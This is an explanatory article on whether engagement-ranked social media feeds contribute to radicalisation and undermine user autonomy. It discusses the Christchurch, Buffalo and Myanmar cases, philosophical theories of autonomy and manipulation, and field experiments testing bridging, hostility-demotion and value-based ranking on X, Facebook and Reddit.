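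Researchers at the University of Auckland doubted his account and searched for his posts on 4chan, where users post anonymously. The Conversation's *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out* describes their method. 4chan's politics board records the time and country of each post, so they could compare posts with his known travels. They also looked for personal details and for grammatical mistakes he made elsewhere, and left out posts that matched on only one or two counts. By 2026 they had found about 400 posts from the five years before the attack, according to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026). In 2015 he was already calling for attacks on places of worship, and in 2018 he wrote of a plan to deal with the mosques in the cities around him.

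The posts illustrate several of the factors that researchers think link exposure to violence. The Conversation's *Christchurch attacks 5 years on* (2024) describes 4chan as the attacker's community, where he imagined he was talking to the same friends for years. Anonymity denied him lasting recognition, and its users most excitedly admired people who carried out attacks. The timeline also illustrates opportunity, since he bought powerful firearms on three occasions over six weeks in March and April 2018 and, in the same period, posted twice about planned racial violence and his admiration for an earlier attacker.

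The Christchurch gunman's racism went back to his school years. RNZ's *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12* reports that he told the Commission he first thought politically about immigration at 12, before YouTube existed. His own account is unreliable, but one of his high school teachers also had to deal with his antisemitism twice.

This evidence seriously weakens the Commission's conclusion that YouTube mattered more to him than extremist forums. 4chan does not personalise what its users see, so its influence on him did not come from an engagement-optimised recommender. YouTube could still have contributed, because people can use both. But his heavy use of YouTube is not evidence of how much of what he watched was recommended and how much he searched for. Outsiders can't check this, because the material submitted to the Commission is permanently suppressed.

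*Decision of Coroner B Windley as to Scope of Issues for Inquiry* (Windley, 2022) included in the scope of the inquest whether the Christchurch mosque attacker's online activity "can be shown to have played a material role in his radicalisation". *Christchurch mosque attack terrorist can be called as inquest witness* (RNZ, October 2025) reported that the second phase of the inquest had adjourned unfinished.

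### Buffalo

In May 2022 a white gunman killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and livestreamed the attack on Twitch. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the role of online platforms and concluded that racist and violent content on "4chan, Reddit, and elsewhere" had radicalised him (Axios, *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say*, 2022). Some experts objected to making online spaces the main focus (Michigan Public, 2022).

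The gunman agreed with the attorney general. According to WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), he said at a 2023 hearing that he had believed what he found online and had "acted out of hate". An offender facing sentencing has a reason to shift some of the blame. Even if he was sincere, he could not know what he would have done if he had not seen that content.

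In his diary, he called himself an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded". Judges quoted these words when they dissented from a ruling in favour of the platforms, which a later section covers. A platform designed to hold people's attention might make a lonely person lonelier and more unwell, and so more receptive to propaganda he finds on another site. Unlike the rabbit hole, this route to violence would not require the platform to recommend extremist videos. The diary makes this route plausible for one man, but he may also have spent so much time online because he was already unwell.

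### Myanmar

The violence in Myanmar was on a much larger scale, with the army driving more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported the next year that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya, in a country where many users knew little of the internet beyond Facebook. Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. In 2022 Amnesty International argued that Facebook's ranking had actively amplified the hatred.

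Soldiers acting under orders could take part without being radicalised by a recommender, so Facebook more plausibly influenced civilians who joined in and a public that tolerated or supported the campaign. The investigations provide strong evidence that people used Facebook to spread incitement, but weaker evidence about the effect of ranking, because nobody could compare what users saw with what a chronological feed would have shown them. The army and its supporters were deliberately posting propaganda, and much of it would have spread under any ranking.

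### Why violence is so hard to measure

A case record can show that a particular person saw certain material, came to believe it and then acted, but not how often this happens, because it leaves out everyone who saw the same material and did not become violent. Larger collections of cases have the same limitation. *Terrorism and the internet* (Binder and Kenyon, 2022) reports evidence of relevant online activity for 61% of 227 terrorists based in Britain between 1998 and 2013, and for 92% of 231 Islamic State terrorists in the United States between 2010 and 2020. Part of that difference probably reflects a general increase in internet use. Neither figure shows how many internet users became terrorists, or whether those who did would have done so anyway.

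In an invented example, a platform has 100 million users, and its recommender shows extremist content to 1% of them. Without these recommendations, each user has a one-in-a-million chance of committing an attack in a given year. The recommendations triple that risk.

| Users | Number | Expected attackers if recommendations have no effect | Expected attackers if they triple the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
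| Shown extremist content | 1 million | 1 | 3 |
| Not shown it | 99 million | 99 | 99 |
| All | 100 million | 100 | 102 |

The recommendations cause two extra attacks a year, which could kill dozens of people, even though all but three of the million people who saw the content attack nobody.

Suppose researchers run an experiment in which 10,000 people get the extremist recommendations and another 10,000 do not. They should expect 0.03 attackers in the first group and 0.01 in the second. Even though the recommendations triple the risk, there is a 97% chance that nobody in the first group attacks anyone. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researchers would need about seven million people in each group, which is far more than all the users who see such content, and no ethics committee would approve the experiment. The large trials on Facebook and X measured attitudes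 among thousands of ordinary users, so they can't exclude an effect of this size on violence.

Single cases can't prove that recommendations raise the risk of an attack either. If the recommendations had no effect, the platform would still have, on average, one attacker a year with extremist videos in their history, and a journalist who examined that history would find the same apparent pathway. If the recommendations tripled the risk, about one in three of the exposed attackers would have attacked without them, and the records might not show which ones.

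Even a complete count of attackers would leave it uncertain whether recommendations contributed to violence. When the expected number of attackers is one a year, chance alone produces three or more in about 8% of years. Many years of data would reduce that problem, but recommenders show extremist content mostly to people who already engage with it. These people might be three times as likely as others to commit violence even if the recommendations had no effect on them.

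Researchers can more realistically study the steps that come before violence and are far more common, such as searching for extremist material, joining a group or discussing how to carry out an attack. If randomly varying recommendations changed how many people took these steps, that would be good evidence that ranking contributes to radicalisation. It wouldn't show how many attacks ranking causes, because most people who take the early steps never carry out an attack.

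## When ranking undermines a user's autonomy

Friends, teachers and newspapers influence what people want without necessarily making them less autonomous. Evidence that ranking influences users therefore doesn't settle whether it undermines their autonomy. That depends on what autonomy requires, which philosophers disagree about. To compare their theories, suppose that Ruth wants less political anger in her life but usually replies to angry posts in her feed. The platform takes each reply as a sign of interest and shows her more angry posts.

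Ruth is free to scroll past the angry posts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns a person's ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the action are her own. People can also lack autonomy in just one respect, like a smoker who manages the rest of life well but can't stop smoking. If the feed had destroyed Ruth's autonomy altogether, other people might be entitled to make decisions for her, as parents do for young children. The plausible complaint is only that she isn't governing herself when she answers angry posts.

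### Endorsing a desire

In Harry Frankfurt's hierarchical account, from 1971, people have desires about their own desires. Ruth's desire to answer a post is a first-order desire. If she also wants that desire not to move her, she has a second-order desire. For Frankfurt, people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to act on the desire that moves them. Gerald Dworkin's similar theory adds the requirement that other people have not manipulated the person's reflection on her desires.

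Frankfurt compared an unwilling addict with a willing one whose craving is equally strong. The unwilling addict does not want to act on his craving but takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt remarked that such a person can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The willing addict does not object to his craving. Strict versions of this approach count him as autonomous even though he could not have resisted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002).

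Whether Ruth resembles the unwilling addict depends on what she wants. A wish for a calmer feed is a first-order desire about posts, and it may just compete with her desire to answer them, as wanting to finish a novel competes with wanting to sleep. She fails Frankfurt's test only if she wants not to be moved by the urge to answer. If she does want that, and replies anyway, the platform is influencing her through an urge she rejects. If she is only slightly embarrassed by her habit, the answer is less clear, because people have many traits they don't fully approve of but that are still their own.

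Critics also ask why second-order desires should be decisive. Ruth's wish to be calmer might come from a lifestyle influencer whom the same platform recommended. She could check that wish against a third-order desire, but the same doubt would apply to that desire and to every higher one. Several philosophers have tried to stop this regress by looking at how a desire developed.

### How the desire developed

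John Christman's historical account sets three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. In plainer terms, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
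3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose Ruth once ignored angry posts. Over two years the platform showed her more of them, she began to answer, and she now considers answering them her duty as a citizen. She passes Frankfurt's test, because she wants to act on her desire to answer. Christman's first condition depends on how she would have reacted if she had watched that desire develop. If she had seen that each reply was bringing her more provocations and making her keener to respond, she might have stopped the change. If she would have stopped it, she is not autonomous with respect to the desire, even if she sincerely defends it now.

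The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Perhaps Ruth grew up in a family that argued over dinner, enjoyed becoming argumentative, and only recently began to wish she could leave strangers alone. Her desire to argue meets Christman's conditions, but she fails Frankfurt's test every time she replies. Christman told Mele that he also meant to require minimal rationality in the present, but Ruth could easily be minimally rational and still dislike her urge to argue.

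The historical test is hard to apply because nobody can observe how Ruth would have reacted to a process she didn't notice. Models of preference shift show how a recommender could produce a desire like hers, but no experiment has shown that a real platform does this. A person may also dislike how a desire developed and still be glad to have it, as when a bullying teacher leaves a pupil with a love of music.

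### Social conditions and power

Ruth might approve of both her desire and its history and still have little say over her feed. Relational accounts of autonomy address this possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that feminist philosophers developed these accounts as an alternative to theories that seem to treat people as isolated individuals. Some hold that a person needs enough self-respect and trust in her own judgement to form a point of view, and that other people can prevent her from developing these. More demanding accounts add that she is not autonomous if others constrain her while she forms her desires and plans, even if she chose to enter that situation.

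On this approach, it matters whether Ruth can change how the platform interprets her replies, whether her children's school shares news only there, and whether the insults she gets in return wear down her confidence. It also matters that the company can change the ranking formula without consulting her.

The table shows how the accounts can differ on three versions of the case, assuming nothing else in Ruth's life threatens her autonomy.

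| Ruth's situation | Hierarchical | Historical | Demanding relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects an urge that she was happy to acquire, and she can easily change her feed | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| She approves of an urge whose growth she would have resisted, and she can easily change her feed | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| She approves of the urge and its history, but the company alone controls the feed and she can't afford to leave | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |

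The relational verdict in the last row faces an important objection. If a person can't be autonomous under someone else's control even when she chose it rationally and without manipulation, then autonomy may be limited to ways of life that the theorist approves of. A political campaigner might understand exactly how a platform works and happily let it choose her opponents. It seems wrong to tell her that her choices are not her own. The company's power over her may still be a concern, since the company could change her feed tomorrow in ways she would reject.

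### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion gives someone reasons to weigh, and coercion removes their acceptable alternatives, but in both cases they usually know what is happening.

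Not every attempt to steer people is manipulative. A nutrition label gives shoppers information openly, whereas a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be exploiting a bias its customers don't notice. A psychiatrist can advertise on a health website without manipulating anyone, but it would be manipulative to show the advertisement only to people with suspected depression, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

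Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms autonomy because it can lead people to pursue ends they have not chosen, or to act for reasons that aren't their own. They think it does so even when the manipulator has good intentions and the person benefits. For example, someone who had fought a bad habit for years would be pleased if it vanished overnight, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. The harm may sometimes be justified, for instance when manipulation is the only way to save a life.

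The platform's influence on Ruth is only partly hidden. She knows that it ranks posts, and if she uses X she can look up how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking. But people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it, and she can't learn from the published weights why she is seeing a particular post. Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, which seems right here.

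It is also unclear whether the platform is exploiting a weakness. A system can predict replies without distinguishing impulsive ones from considered ones. The case for exploitation would be stronger if the platform looked for moments when Ruth was tired or upset. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

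Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that manipulation need not be hidden. They think a person can understand exactly how someone is manipulating her and still fall for it. Ruth could study the ranking code and still click on the posts she wishes she didn't want to see. On Frankfurt's account, the problem is that she acts on a desire she rejects, whether or not the manipulation is hidden.

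Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated without losing autonomy. In their example, Cordula uses an app called Breakthrough, which reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question social expectations. She stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and she fully endorses the change. They think the app has manipulated her but she is autonomous. The example isn't decisive. The app is open about its purpose and encourages reflection, so Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulates her.

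Klenk and Hancock also argue more generally that manipulation might have influenced any of the earlier reasons that led someone to endorse a choice, so a theory that required all those reasons to be free of manipulation would count hardly anyone as autonomous. They conclude that researchers need to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy instead of assuming that it does.

A company can wrong people even if no test shows that its feed changed their behaviour. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish between acting autonomously and having a right to be treated as someone who can run her own life. If a platform promotes misleading clickbait and a user recognises the trick, she has kept her autonomy in the first sense, but the platform has still treated her as a consumer to exploit. This complaint does depend on what the company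 designed the feed to do.

### Can an algorithm manipulate anyone?

If manipulation must be intentional, a recommender may be incapable of it. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe two views of whether computers can have intentions. The traditional view is that computers only carry out the intentions of the people who build or own them. The other is that a modern system can count as an agent with goals, because it models its surroundings and succeeds when it gets users to act as its objective requires.

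The traditional view doesn't fully clear the company. Its engineers may have intended only to increase replies, not to exploit people like Ruth. But if they discover that many of the extra replies come from people who regret them, and keep the system because it works so well, their intention becomes much closer to the one Susser and colleagues describe.

Neither Frankfurt's test nor Christman's first condition depends on the intentions of whatever influenced the person. An addict can take a drug against his own will even though a drug has no intentions. The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful with the word "manipulation", and intention matters for assigning blame, but the objection doesn't show that Ruth is governing herself when she replies.

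### What people want to want

Several arguments about recommenders build on Frankfurt's distinction. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) questions the claim by companies such as Netflix that they give users what they desire. It argues that recommenders may rely on a "voyeuristic mode" of engagement rather than active wanting. By bypassing what people want to want, they risk controlling users.

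Brown explains why clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of second-order desires. Suppose a user skips one video and then spends twelve seconds on another. They may like such videos and want more, or think them a waste of time but find this one eye-catching. They may have hated it, or not watched it because their spouse was talking to them. The platform records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that current recommenders work against users' second-order desires "by design".

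That conclusion is a little too strong. A librarian who knows only what a reader last borrowed also doesn't know the reader's second-order desires, but does no harm by suggesting something similar. For most posts about cooking or football, people probably have no conflicting desires for the platform to misread. Ruth's more specific problem is that the platform treats the actions she regrets as requests and gives her more opportunities to repeat them. It is hard to say how common this is. The audit that found a mismatch between X users' values and the posts X amplified is only indirect evidence.

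Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders should learn meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. They classify the possible combinations like this:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves of that preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Disapproves of it** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

If Ruth enjoys arguing but wishes she didn't, arguing is a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise and is unhappy about that has a guilty hatred. A person may be content to keep a guilty pleasure, so a platform would also need to know which preferences she would like to have in future. Someone who dislikes mushrooms, for instance, might want to start enjoying them. People also care about how their preferences change. They usually welcome changes that come from learning or from experiences they sought out, and object when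 someone else changes their preferences without permission.

Carroll and colleagues' method penalises recommenders for moving users' tastes away from set baselines, such as the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. That penalty can also discourage changes that a user would welcome. To avoid this, Ashton and Franklin propose letting users decide which changes they want. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content. A platform could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

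Correcting an inferred taste is fairly simple, but to get consent for changing someone's preferences, a platform would have to predict how each recommendation will affect them. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then legitimately change their preferences. If Ruth's feed were full of people who praised fearless argument, she might come to see her guilty pleasure as a virtue and happily agree to more angry posts. Her consent would satisfy Frankfurt's test but might fail Christman's, so a platform that asked for permission would still need to show that it had not caused the user to agree.

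### Evidence on self-control

Real people have conflicts like Ruth's, at least over how long they spend on their phones. Brown reports an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let participants set screen-time limits they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The economists concluded that people use digital media more than they would have chosen in advance.

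People who expected to stick to their plans would have little use for a limit they couldn't easily override, so the result is good evidence that many people want to restrain an urge they expect to have later. It fits the finding that people felt they had spent their time less well when recommendations matched what they wanted rather than their ideals.

But participants kept most of their screen time after the 16% fall, so this is not evidence that people reject their phone use as a whole. The participants were also less helpless than Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since a simple tool helped them cut down. The experiment didn't isolate ranking, because people can also lose track of time with games, messages or a chronological feed. It measured how much people used their phones, whereas Ruth's complaint is about what she sees and does there, and a time limit would remove her sister's photographs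 along with the angry posts.

The economists also give priority to what people choose in advance, but people don't always endorse that choice on reflection. Someone who sets a strict limit on Sunday may have good reason to stay online longer on Wednesday, perhaps because a friend needs to talk.

Even so, the experiment weakens the common argument that users who stay on a platform must be content with their feed because they could leave. Participants could already put their phones down before the experiment began, but most accepted help once it was available. Leaving is also a crude remedy, because users lose their friends' posts and useful news along with the posts that make them angry.

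The option of leaving still matters, because a platform that people can easily abandon is not coercing them. The relational complaint is also weaker if Ruth knows she can switch to a chronological feed in a few seconds. An easy exit makes less difference to Frankfurt's test, because the desire that leads her to reply may also stop her from switching. According to research Brown cites, many users don't see the value of the controls platforms already provide. Some may be happy with their feeds, while others may have found that the controls do little.

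### Editors, filters and self-knowledge

Newspaper editors also influence readers, and many choose stories to provoke them. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that people's choices always depend partly on their surroundings, so autonomy can't mean freedom from all influence. It matters more whether people can recognise an influence and take it into account. Tabloid readers can tell that an editor wants to shock them, and they can discuss the front page with others who have seen it.

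A personalised feed also adapts to Ruth's individual behaviour. A newspaper editor cannot see that she lost her temper last night and print three more provocative stories in her copy this morning. The difference is one of degree, since tabloid editors also learn which headlines sell. The comparison is a convincing reply to the claim that selecting content is itself a threat to autonomy, but a much weaker defence of a system that learns from a person's lapses and gives her more of whatever caused them.

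Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that people have limited time and attention, so a recommender that removes irrelevant options or unreliable sources may also help them choose more in line with their goals. A feed that showed Ruth less anger, as she wished, would support her autonomy, while a chronological feed might not, because it would still show her every angry post by the people she follows.

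They also warn that recommenders can change how people see themselves. If a platform keeps treating Ruth as someone who loves political arguments, she may start to think of herself that way. They worry too that repetitive recommendations weaken critical thinking by shielding people from unfamiliar views. This concern is less persuasive here, since the evidence that ranking shuts out opposing political news is weak. Ruth sees plenty of people who disagree with her, but mostly in a form that makes her want to argue with them.

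Brown is more optimistic about self-knowledge. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix was recommending more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and that Spotify had suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She then realised that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms for self-knowledge give up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that House used the recommendations to raise a question and answered it herself, rather than simply accepting what the algorithms suggested.

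People can also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves from a feed. In Brown's invented example, Farah is a progressive Muslim whose feed contains a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She decides she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives. In fact, the platform chose the content mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. Ruth could similarly conclude that she is an unusually angry person, even though the platform is showing the same posts to everyone in her town.

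Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what they mean by saying that "similar" users liked something. He also wants users to have more control, but recognises that this could make self-discovery less likely. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she might never have come across the one that made her think. He also suggests that platforms describe the pattern they have detected and ask whether the user wants more of the same. Ruth could then learn how often she answers angry posts and decline to see more of them.

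## What happens when platforms rank for something else

A platform that wants to stop rewarding angry replies can drop ranking, but switching people to chronological feeds has done little to change their political attitudes. The platform can also keep ranking posts but score them differently. Researchers have tried several alternative scores on real users, mostly with small effects.

### How the alternatives score a post

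Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses this principle to decide which Community Notes, its user-written corrections, appear under posts. A platform can count each side's votes or predict them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find a post. The lower rating became the score:

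bridging score = min(Democrats' rating, Republicans' rating)

Democrats might rate an attack on Republicans 5 while Republicans rate it 1, so it scores 1, the lower of the two ratings. A report on road repairs that both groups rate 3 scores 3 and ranks higher. If the platform ranked by predicted engagement instead, the attack could rank higher because of Democrats' enthusiasm alone.

The same trial tested a method that scores a post by its wording instead of its likely audience. Software estimates how much compassion, curiosity and reasoning the post contains, then subtracts half of a score for rhetoric such as moral outrage and half of a score for insults and similar abuse.

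A narrower approach moves hostile political posts down and leaves the rest of the feed alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, had a language model check each political post for eight features. They included dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and biased treatment of political facts. Each feature added a point, and a post with at least four points counted as hostile. The researchers moved it down the feed by this amount:

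places moved = position in the feed × points × 10

A post in third place with five points therefore dropped 150 places. The idea of turning social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a ranking score comes from *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023).

Platforms can also add predicted survey answers, such as whether a post was worth the user's time, to the weighted sum. In the earlier example, a provocative remark about immigration scored 0.270 and a holiday photograph scored 0.132. Suppose the user would call the photograph worth their time with probability 0.6 and the remark with probability 0.3. If the survey answer has a weight of 0.5, the photograph ranks higher, with 0.432 to the remark's 0.420. At a weight of 0.4, the remark still ranks higher, so adding a survey question changes little unless the platform gives it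 enough weight.

Users can also state general values instead of judging posts. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 basic values as the audit that compared X users' values with their feeds. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gave each value a weight from −1 to 1:

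score = Σ (user's weight × strength of the value in the post)

If a user sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post with a strength of 3 for caring and 2 for wealth scores 2.

Some services let users replace the whole ranking. Bluesky users can subscribe to feeds that other people have built. Mastodon is a network of separately run servers, and people who join can pick one whose rules they like.

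### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested demotion without X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts X sent to their For You feed, usually about 35 at a time. The extension sent them to the researchers' server, which scored and reordered them before they appeared on screen. This added a delay of about three seconds when someone first opened the feed. The control groups had the same delay, so it couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

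The 1,256 people who finished the study were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers left everyone's feed alone for the first three. For the next week, one experiment moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds, and a separate experiment added them to other people's feeds. The researchers couldn't access all of X's posts, so they took the added ones from the feeds of other participants with the same politics.

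| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Someone who rated the other party's supporters at 30 out of 100 would typically have moved to about 32 when the researchers moved hostile posts down the feed. The true average increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to four points. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to three years of change in American attitudes, but that change was only about 0.7 points a year. The national change has also lasted, whereas the researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment and don't know whether the effect persisted. In surveys inside the feed, participants reported about five points less anger when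 the researchers moved hostile posts down, and about five points more when they added them. Neither difference appeared in the survey after the experiment.

The two effects were about the same size, although the experiment that reduced polarising content changed people's exposure about four times as much as the one that increased it. This fits the Facebook researchers' warning that adding polarising content might do more than removing the same amount. The support is weak because the confidence intervals are wide and the added posts were among the most hostile available.

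The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in how much people used X. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version published in *Science* in 2025 reported that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. They engaged slightly more often with the posts they did see.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and lasted longer. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American adults to one of the five rankings or a control group. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankings started later than others, so some people had altered feeds for less than six months.

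| Ranking | Change to the feed | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts and comments up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves insults and outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
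| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that supporters of both parties would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserts news from 95 reliable sources with varied politics, on subjects that interest the user | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the altered feeds would be less polarised than a random person from the control group about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On the 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, partly because people liked their own side less, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

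The result was only just statistically significant, though the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction. The trial was too small to establish which ranking worked best. Experts selected these five for their likely benefits, and chronological feeds, which nobody designed to reduce polarisation, did not reduce it. Stafford therefore goes too far when he suggests, in *Another algorithm is possible*, that most alternatives to the platforms' own rankings would reduce polarisation.

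The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the contrast with Meta's 2020 experiments mostly to the choice of rankings. Sample size and precision could also explain it. The Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded content could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, over four times what Stray and colleagues found, so it could have missed an effect as small as theirs.

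Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The team doesn't know why X differed. Stafford speculates that X had promoted provocative content so heavily that people found the other rankings a relief. But one of the five rankings, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X. The trial is good evidence that a platform can make its feed less polarising without losing much of its users' time. Even researchers who want reform care about keeping users. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who studies alternative rankings, pointed out in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that a better algorithm has little value if users leave.

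Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The survey asked whether, on each platform, they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. News can be depressing, and both rankings inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. A platform that judged these two rankings by user surveys would probably have rejected them, even though Add News had the largest estimated effect on polarisation.

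Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on well-being or empathy for the other party, but trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### What browser extensions miss

The extensions worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants still saw the platform's usual ranking when they scrolled on a phone, so changing every feed could have a larger effect than either trial measured.

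Creators had no reason to change what they posted, because the experiments altered the feeds of only a few thousand people. If a whole platform favoured bridging posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them. Stray and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect. The effect could also weaken, since creators exploited earlier rankings and could learn to phrase attacks in compassionate language.

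The trial also did not measure effects that spread between users. A participant who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would make friends' feeds calmer. But most of those friends were not in the trial, so their feeds were still full of other people's hostile posts. Researchers would need to change the ranking for whole communities to measure these effects.

The extensions also reordered posts that the platforms had already selected, largely by predicted engagement. Three of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could replace or add posts, but none controlled how the platform searched for candidate posts. The software did not move videos or photographs without captions. The results therefore provide little evidence about a feed such as TikTok's, where the platform chooses nearly everything and most of it is video. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent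 experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker similarly argue that findings about Facebook may not apply to TikTok, and that old findings about Twitter may not apply to X.

None of these trials measured radicalisation to violence. Stray and colleagues asked people how justified partisan violence was and whether it was acceptable to send threats to the other party's leaders, and found no effect. Piccardi and colleagues asked about similar attitudes, and none changed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Both teams measured the opinions of ordinary partisans, and neither set out to study people already watching extremist content.

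### Feeds ranked by users' values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people can tell that a feed reflects the values they chose. In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took posts from each person's own For You feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants saw this feed beside X's ranking, without labels, and correctly identified which contained more of the value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 90% of the time when the value was caring, but only 47% of the time when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

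In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feeds change. They later recognised their feed 73% of the time when they had adjusted one slider, but only about 62% of the time when they had adjusted more than one. Someone who uses several sliders may struggle to tell whether they are working. The sliders also cover only 19 values, which leaves out some common wishes. Ruth, who wanted less political anger, would find no slider for anger.

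For the 47 people who could adjust every slider, the order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings do not reflect the values people want to see. But their formula used engagement only to break ties, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. The study shows that this kind of control can work for a few minutes in an experiment, but it didn't test whether people would keep using these feeds, or whether the feeds would change their attitudes or make them happier.

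### Agreement and accuracy

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, compared rankings by their effects on beliefs, and published the final version of the study in 2026. About 500 Americans first voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their own opinion on each topic, saw three of the arguments, and gave their opinion again. The researchers chose the three arguments in one of five ways:

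- at random;
- by the total number of votes, for or against;
- by upvotes from people with the participant's own politics, as a simple version of personalised engagement ranking;
- by how evenly liberals and conservatives had upvoted them (bridging);
- by upvotes from the other side, plus the number of people on the participant's own side who had passed over them without voting.

Burton and colleagues call the last method intelligence-based ranking. It aims to show people good arguments that their own side tends to overlook.

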